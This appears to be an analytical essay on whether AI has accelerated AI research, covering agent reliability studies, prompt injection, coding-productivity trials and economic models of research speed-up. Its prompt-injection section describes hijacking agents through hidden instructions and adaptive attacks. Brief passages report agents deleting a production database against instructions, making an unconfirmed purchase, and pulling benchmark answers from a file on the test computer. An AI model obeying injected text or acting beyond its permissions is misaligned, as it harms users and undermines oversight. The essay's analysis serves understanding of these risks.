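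Small slips in counting and arithmetic now belong among the fixed flaws, at least for models that reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 could count the Ds in a word that its predecessor miscounted. Such models have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where one slip can ruin a long proof. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Marcus and Davis themselves as saying that winning such a medal is so hard that even very successful mathematicians may mention it on their CVs all their lives. The evidence on malformed hands is weaker because it comes from everyday impressions, not a count.

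Marcus also has much broader complaints. In 2022 he published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In a late 2024 interview with Big Think, he described the wall as problems with planning, reasoning, reliability, understanding how the world works, and telling facts from misinformation, and said that "none of those problems have been solved."

By the end of 2026, developers had greatly reduced three of the five flaws. The clearest case is reasoning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a belief about distances between points in the plane that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "Clearly impressive". Planning has also improved, if success at tasks with many steps is a fair measure of it. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy on these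 tasks rising steadily across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, with the weakest at 16.7% and the strongest at 80.0%. Models have also become better at telling facts from falsehoods. The best model's share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from about a third to 12% in a year.

Reliability has improved much less, as the Princeton results below show. Understanding of how the world works is the hardest item to score. Simanaitis (2026) quotes Marcus on a model that ranked first on a standard chest X-ray test without access to any of the images. Marcus takes this to mean that something is "deeply wrong". But if a model can do that well without the images, the test is faulty too, and a better score on it would not have shown that the model understood anything.

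None of the five broad complaints is fully fixed, while many of the narrow ones are. This is partly because a model can definitively pass a narrow test like the question about the frogs, while a broad complaint like "reasoning" has no clear point at which it counts as fixed. A list of broad flaws will therefore show slower progress than a list of narrow ones, even if both describe the same models.

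Who does the scoring also matters. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus scored about twenty statements from his own 2022 article. He marked most of them "still true" and withdrew none, although he noted some progress on toxic language. Several of the statements concern industry hype or the market for humanoid robots, so they cannot measure whether AI flaws get fixed. The GPT-3 prompts are a better list because other people can run them and check the grading.

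### Agents that fail on the next attempt

An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for example by browsing the web, editing files or issuing refunds. It may do a task correctly and then fail at the same task an hour later. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this and related weaknesses in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

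The Princeton team used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Afterwards it asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, say that they fixed their list of twelve measures before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice. This is a useful precaution, though researchers in 2026 already knew which weaknesses had survived. The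 twelve measures fall into four groups:

| Group | What the team measured | Progress over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, take similar steps and cost about the same | Little |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models cope with failures and new formats; rewording still hurts some |
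| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), and whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination) | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm could follow | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

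Even this list contains flaws that developers have largely fixed. An agent in 2026 usually copes when a server stops responding.

The team scores consistency of outcomes by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of the five runs that succeed, and averaging the results. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. The average ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents.

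Five failures also score 1, which makes it hard to use the measure to track whether flaws are being fixed. The least accurate agent, which solves 16.7% of tasks, scores 0.80, while one that solves 66.5% scores 0.69. When an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it three times in five, it becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Some of the lack of progress on consistency may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they previously couldn't.

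The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and runs from 0.69 to 0.87. The team reports safety separately, because a rare disaster would hardly affect an average. From the least to the most reliable agent, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82, robustness from 0.92 to 0.94 and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84. Predictability therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the difference in the overall score.

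The predictability score is also less independent of accuracy than the team intended. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.33 if it solved 17% of them and 0.83 if it solved 80%, though it would be no better at recognising its own failures. The discrimination score measures that ability, and a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 and the least accurate 0.57.

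These results are the sceptics' best evidence on reliability. The four models the team added for the final version, all released in 2026, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton University. If AI was speeding up research in early 2026, it had not improved this measure by mid-year. The study predates the autumn releases, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

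It also covers only two sets of tasks and connects the models to their tools in only one way for each. An error in the preprint gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, and the reported range for consistency was 30% to 75%. Anyone who compared that range with the corrected one would see a large improvement that came only from the change in formula. The team also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from copies online, and blocked access to both for the final version.

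Rabanser and colleagues concede that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and a model that reads it follows those instructions instead of its user's. Programmers have known about this weakness since 2022. It arises because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

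The Princeton scores do not cover prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues list it among the known failures of robustness but tested no deliberate attacks. In Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, the same group stresses that agents are unreliable "even without adversaries". Adversaries make the problem harder, and Rabanser and colleagues cite *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on attacks that adapt to defences against prompt injection and get past them.

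The success rate of prompt injection can mislead unless it is reported with the number of attempts. Suppose a hidden instruction works 1% of the time and attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%. But if the attacker then makes 1,000 attempts, the chance returns to 63%, and victims are no safer despite the tenfold improvement in the rate.

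Two companies' figures are comparable only if testers used the same attacks, allowed the same number of attempts and kept the same safeguards on. Counting attacks reported in the news would not help, because that number rises as people use the models more, as does the number of reported invented citations.

### Why a flaw may last when research is fast

Prompt injection persists partly because attackers respond to every defence. Other flaws also persist for reasons that have little to do with the speed of research, and each of these reasons can be tested.

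Some flaws may persist because developers haven't tried very hard to fix them. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Axios that the makers of AI systems optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and completed tasks, none of which is the same as truth. Davis and Marcus likewise wrote in 2022 that nobody was trying to ensure that a new model could still solve everything its predecessor could, or even measuring whether it did. We can test this explanation by watching what happens once developers have a reason to care about a flaw. A rapid fall in errors, like Google's cut in wrong answers in early 2026, would support the explanation, while years of deliberate effort without improvement would refute it.

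The Princeton results may contain another example. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency hardly improved. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models for calibration and safety, but they cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret.

Developers could remove some flaws only by giving up something that customers value more. An agent that asked its user to approve every click would be hard to hijack but tiresome to use. Perfect consistency can also be undesirable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a creative writing assistant would be terrible if it produced the same story every time. A flaw involves a trade-off if a developer can reduce it at will by accepting less helpfulness. Research has made progress when the flaw shrinks and helpfulness stays the same.

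For a flaw that attackers try to exploit, the test requires two rates. The first is how often a fixed collection of old attacks still works. The second is how often attackers succeed when they have studied the latest defences and can invent new attacks. If the first rate falls from one model to the next while the second stays level, developers are improving their defences and attackers are keeping up. If neither falls, developers have made no progress even against the old attacks, so attackers' adaptation doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

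People also expect more of a model as they give it more to do. In 2020, GPT-3 wrote silly continuations of stories about frogs, but by 2025, agents had access to databases and payment details. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They also mention OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation (a dozen eggs for $31, according to a Washington Post headline they cite).

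A person who checks every suggestion may be happy with an agent that gets 90% of tasks right, but few would let it work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues think that accuracy in high-stakes autonomous work would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern. A model can therefore make a tenth as many errors as before and still fall short of what people now want. To find out whether the standard has risen, one can test the new model on the old task with the old pass mark.

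A persistent flaw is better evidence of slow research when none of these explanations applies. Poor discrimination on GAIA nearly meets this condition. The tasks are fixed, nobody is attacking the agents, and an agent could get better at identifying its wrong answers without becoming less helpful. But outsiders do not know how hard developers have tried to fix the flaw.

### Marcus's case that the survivors matter most

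When Alexander pointed out in 2022 that models kept getting better, Marcus agreed in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* but considered the point limited. In his 2024 review, he acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" but maintained that scaling had not solved any of the problems he had named. Marcus thinks the share of flaws fixed doesn't matter, because the remaining flaws are the ones that prevent general intelligence.

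In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander summarises the underlying argument that a ridiculous mistake shows a model lacks the ability to model the world. On this view, even if enough training data removed every known mistake, the model would be using something like a giant lookup table and would still lack that ability. Alexander replies that people don't have clean models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well.

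Marcus traces the surviving flaws to a cause he has written about since 1998. His *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* says that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data but run into trouble outside it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) similarly attributes newer models' strength in mathematics and coding to the huge amounts of verified data that developers can generate in those fields but not for the open-ended real world.

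If this is right, the remaining flaws should be concentrated in open-ended tasks, and the Princeton results fit that. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which has fixed tools and rules, but barely improved on GAIA, where an agent must navigate the web. Rabanser and colleagues warn that task difficulty or their test setup may also contribute to the difference.

His reply has a weakness, because if critics decide which flaws matter only after seeing which survive, no amount of repair can count against them. This objection doesn't apply to reliability, which Marcus named long in advance. He listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning*, a paper he finished around the end of 2017, and the interviewer in AI Podcast's *Gary Marcus* summarises one of them as the reliability and engineering of real-world systems. But in 2020 he and Davis also treated everyday common-sense mistakes as important,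 offering them in *GPT-3, Bloviator* as evidence that GPT-3 had "no idea what it's talking about". If later models stop making those mistakes, the repairs should carry as much weight as he and Davis originally gave the mistakes.

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus writes that he expects the field to do better eventually, but probably with "an AI that is structured differently". He also told The Star (*Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, 2025) that going all-in on language models starves any better alternative. If he is right, laboratories could double the speed of their language-model research and still leave hallucination and unreliability in place, because they would be working faster on the wrong method. These surviving flaws would be weak evidence against a present speed-up, though they could still stall a runaway feedback loop.

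## What trials and company data show about faster coding

If AI has doubled the speed of a laboratory's research, it must have sped up at least some of the work a great deal, and companies report large gains in coding. Randomised trials are the best way to check these reports, because they separate AI's effect from everything else that changes over time. But most trials tested older tools on programmers outside the leading AI laboratories. Those laboratories have more recent figures, but they come from counting code or asking staff, and both methods tend to overestimate the gains.

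### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the projects as large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers had been contributing to them for an average of five years.

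Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task, so the tasks with AI should have been about as hard, on average, as those without it. The programmers had to describe each task before the toss, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

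The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI (1/0.80), but they were working 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by about half.

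Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

These findings are about experts working on familiar code, who mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that more reliable models might speed up even these programmers.

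The trial is good evidence against claims of large gains for such programmers in early 2025. But it does not support the argument from unfixed flaws, because it fits the view that humans had done most of the work that had failed to fix hallucination by then.

### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many programmers were using coding agents such as Claude Code. The trial gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) announced that the data had become an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

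The ten returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By these estimates, the two groups worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it, but both intervals include no difference.

But more and more programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One told METR of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

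A made-up example shows how this can hide a large gain. A programmer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 10%. A trial will also understate the gain if the programmers whom AI helps most don't take part.

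Other problems made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One programmer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that its raw estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

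That conclusion assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and the programmers in the first trial badly misjudged its average effect. Programmers may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work easier, even when it saves no time. Still, METR's reading seems right for at least some of the missing tasks, because a programmer can easily misjudge a saving of 20% but is very unlikely to mistake a 20-hour job for a 2-hour one.

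### Trials that found gains

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest randomised evidence, combining experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, these companies gave randomly chosen programmers access to GitHub Copilot, then an elaborate autocomplete and simpler than later tools. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests per week. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review and merge into the shared code.

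With a standard error of 10.3 points, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. A second Accenture experiment, which the researchers abandoned after large layoffs, gave an estimate of a 39% drop, but with a standard error nearly as large. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. Microsoft had to end its experiment early because programmers in the control group wanted Copilot too. METR later had a similar problem with people unwilling to go without AI.

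Cui and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced programmers, which partly explains why METR's experts had such different results. The measures also differed. METR timed tasks that the programmers had defined in advance, while Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which can increase simply because people divide their work into smaller pieces.

Newer trials also disagree. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment with 151 professional developers in which AI cut the median time for a task by 30.7%. Extending that code later, without AI, took other developers about as long as extending code written without AI. But PPC Land reports that in a trial Anthropic published in early 2026, 52 engineers learning an unfamiliar Python library were only marginally faster with AI. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about what they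 had just used, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand.

No randomised trial has yet produced a reliable estimate for the coding agents of 2026. The best substitute is *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. The study estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never used either. The engineers merged 24% more than that over nearly four months, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading.

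Most of these engineers could already use older AI tools, so the 24% is a gain on top of whatever those provided. Some of the gain may not come from AI, because the engineers chose when to start, and some may have started just as a busy project began. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false starting date in October 2025, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a coincidence in January. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI. In a separate analysis, engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code.

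More merged code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites Demirer and colleagues, who traced the effects of AI coding tools through to finished products and found more new applications on software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. There is also no simple way to average all these results. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts across the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used five.

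### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

No trial has found anything close to the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reports for the second quarter of 2026. Most of that rise is recent. Kwa puts the multiple at 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

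Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice among those years does not matter, but including 2025 would raise the baseline. Anthropic also attributes the figure to its "typical engineer", although Kwa points out that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people running many agents at once could therefore account for much of the increase.

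The contrast with Microsoft's 24% is less extreme than it looks. Anthropic compares its engineers' output with what they produced when AI wrote almost none of their code, while Microsoft measured what one more tool added. Anthropic also counts lines of code rather than pull requests, which can each contain ten lines or ten thousand. But Anthropic's figure has no control group, so nobody can say how much code its engineers would have merged in 2026 without AI.

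### How Kwa gets from code to research

The formula that took Kwa from eight times the code to 2.83 times the research output is the Cobb-Douglas function. It is the simplest common production function, a formula for how much output a given amount of each input yields:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, such as choosing experiments and reading, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If AI multiplies C by 8 and N stays the same, output is multiplied by 8^β, which is 2.83 when β is one half.

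N can stay the same because, under this formula, a researcher who divides their time optimally spends a share β of it on coding, however fast the coding goes. Faster coding therefore produces more code without changing the time spent on other work.

The result depends heavily on β. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, eight times the code would double their output, and at 70% their output would rise 4.3 times. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people thought reasonable when asked, and admits being very unsure about it.

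The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, written σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how readily one can replace the other. If the time needed to produce a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work that people choose rises by about σ per cent. When σ is 0, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is very large, one can easily replace the other.

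A more general function allows any constant value of σ:

Y = [β C^ρ + (1−β) N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Researchers now change how they divide their time when AI speeds up coding, so eight times the code no longer means that coding is eight times faster. If g is the speed-up per hour of coding, researcher uplift is [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)), and the amount of code rises by g^σ divided by uplift^(σ−1). With σ at 2 and β at one half, uplift is simply (g + 1)/2. A speed-up of 4.83 then gives an uplift of 2.91, and code rises by 4.83²/2.91, which is the required 8. Kwa's results for other values are surprisingly similar:

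| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code then requires a very large speed-up per hour of coding, and the hours saved go into other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of the day coding, so part of the extra code comes from the additional hours and the speed-up per hour is smaller. Uplift is near 2.8 in both cases. This is partly luck, because the eightfold rise in code is close to the roughly 7.4-fold rise at which the estimate is least sensitive to σ.

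Anthropic could narrow the range of plausible values for σ by recording how its researchers spend their time. Kwa already considers values below 0.5 implausible, since they would mean that coding had become more than 23 times faster and took up less than 17% of the working day.

AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by setting the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on routine code. If researchers used to spend 70% of their coding time on routine code, the rise in merged lines implies that AI lets them write routine code about 14 times faster and high-stakes code 2.4 times faster, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.39. Other plausible splits of coding time give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

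### How much of the code is real

All these estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, although AI-written code can be wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (interval 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase after correcting for this is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

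Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, and code per person has more than tripled since then. Newer Claude models don't seem to be much wordier than older ones, so most of that later increase must have another cause.

The extra code could be barely worth having. Tom Cunningham, whom Kwa credits with the term, calls such work "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because they take little effort with AI. Such tasks may be common. METR (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey according to which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise. One METR employee checked eight of their own pull requests and put the share at nearly half, measured by how long the work would have taken by hand.

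In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, staff describe using agents to work in unfamiliar code, to do jobs they would have put off, and to explore. Some of this could be valuable in research, where a quick exploration may prevent a month of work on a bad idea. But about half of the staff who described losing time to the agents cited wrong or poor output.

Kwa's calculation also requires researchers to divide their time sensibly between coding and everything else. They may not, if only because writing code with AI is fun. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, yet they used it on most of them and it slowed them down. They clearly were not choosing the fastest way to work, though they were less used to these tools than Anthropic's staff are.

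Nate Rush, a co-author of that trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring it from a single measure. In a comment that Kwa published with the model, Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Anthropic would then have closer to 2.5 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which staff the figure covers. If most of the new code comes from people building products, it is weak evidence about research.

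Rush's discounts and Kwa's assumption that they are small are both guesses. The discount for low-value code may be somewhat too large, because the production function already makes each extra line worth less than the one before. The basic estimate would also rise, from 2.83 to 3.22, if AI made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding. Kwa estimates the effect of coding agents alone at about 2.5, but a range from 1.6 to 2.8 seems fairer. The research speed-up would be lower still, because researchers also need compute.

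### What staff say about their own speed

In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, its research staff estimated a higher gain, with a median of four times. The question was better than most because it asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks (those people take on only because AI makes them easier). But Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

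It is hard to say how much lower the real gain is, because METR knows of only one study that compared people's estimates with measurements of the same work, its own 2025 trial. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the 16 programmers in that trial, their estimated fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. But nobody knows whether that factor applies to people with far more practice and far better tools.

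Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. When asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, the median answer was three times as long. Three questions about how much more valuable their work had become gave medians from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might, for example, use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

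Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's staff, who know how wrong the programmers in the 2025 trial were, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

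Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The earlier figure is close to the estimate of programmers in the trial, who believed at about that time that AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it actually made them slower. An increase in such estimates is some evidence that AI has become more helpful, but they don't reliably show how much it helps.

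METR took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven staff members. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while most of the others usually ran one.

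METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on how much more productive people became, because the sessions leave out everything people did without AI and the model usually estimated longer times than the staff did. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and sits in meetings for the other half is 2.5 times as productive overall, the average of 4 and 1. Averaging assumes that extra code can perfectly replace meetings. With a Cobb-Douglas function, the researcher would be twice as productive.

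Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR found that the survey provided hardly any evidence because it had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse and a poorly framed question. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

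METR recommends that surveys ask about value instead of speed, include more people, and ask managers or productivity researchers about the staff as a whole. Until Anthropic runs such a survey, the best available comparison is between the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value from METR's survey and the 1.6- to 2.8-fold gain estimated from merged code. Anthropic's researchers probably use AI more heavily than the people METR surveyed, so their gain may well be larger than METR found. But both methods are more likely to overstate AI's help than to understate it, and verbose code inflates only the merged-code estimate. A roughly twofold uplift for Anthropic's researchers in mid-2026 is therefore easier to defend than the fourfold gain they reported.

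## How compute and experiments limit the gain from faster coding

A twofold researcher uplift would not double the speed of research, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and coding agents don't give them more chips. Testing takes up most of a laboratory's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training.

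Coding agents also need some of these chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think such spending is probably still small compared with salaries and experiments. If this spending keeps growing, agents will compete for chips with the experiments they help write.

### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

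Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed the rule that turns Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.83 into a research speed-up of about 1.77:

research speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour means researcher uplift, and compute means the amount available for experiments, relative to the amount before. The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that if everyone worked X times as fast and had X times as much compute for experiments, research would go X times as fast. If compute stays the same, doubling the speed of research takes about 3.5 times the labour, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

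The rule gives the speed of research at one moment and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The exponents are a personal guess, and the results vary a lot across the range that Greenblatt finds plausible:

| Exponent on labour | Research speed-up from 2 times the labour | Research speed-up from 2.83 times the labour | Labour needed to double research speed |
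|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 10 times |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.07 | 2.7 times |

Another way to estimate the exponents is from laboratories' budgets. If a laboratory divides its money to get the most research, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget, so 1% more of an input with a one-third share raises research output by about a third of 1%. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of the money AI companies spend on research. Their central estimate of two thirds leaves an exponent of one third for labour. With that exponent, 2.83 times the labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes 8 times the labour.

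But budget shares measure what a laboratory gains by hiring more people, while Greenblatt's rule is about making the same people faster. Greenblatt considers extra speed much more valuable than extra people. Many research steps depend on the result of the previous one, so ten people can't finish ten successive steps as quickly as one person working at ten times the speed. So the right exponent for AI's help is probably higher than one third, but nobody knows by how much.

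Anthropic seems to have assumed a much lower exponent. In the report accompanying Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it had observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold uplift, so the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Greenblatt's rule gives 5.3, even after allowing for the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, and a model Greenblatt cites from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about 8. With Greenblatt's other assumptions, a requirement of 40 implies an exponent of about 0.25, below the range in the table. Anthropic may instead have meant that its survey answers were too inflated to take literally.

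### If researchers have to wait for their experiments

Under Greenblatt's rule, the gain from adding labour has no upper limit, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Researchers can use less compute by designing experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas before testing them, or trying an idea on a small model and extrapolating. But they may eventually have to run a large experiment and wait for the result.

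Suppose a project spends 55% of its time on researchers' work and 45% on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the researchers 2.83 times as fast, the project takes 0.45 + 0.55/2.83, or 0.64, of its original time, which is a speed-up of 1.55. Even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait for the experiments, so the speed-up could never exceed 1/0.45, or 2.2.

This example corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute. The measure is the same one that Kwa used for code and other work, and Greenblatt's rule corresponds to an elasticity of 1. With the same starting shares, other elasticities give these research speed-ups:

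| Elasticity | 2.83 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace compute at all) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.77 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 4.8 | 35 |

At the uplift Anthropic may have today, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute has little effect on the pace of research unless it is close to zero. Its effect becomes enormous with a hundred times the labour, so people who disagree about an intelligence explosion can still agree fairly closely about how much AI is speeding up research now.

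### Opposite answers from the same data

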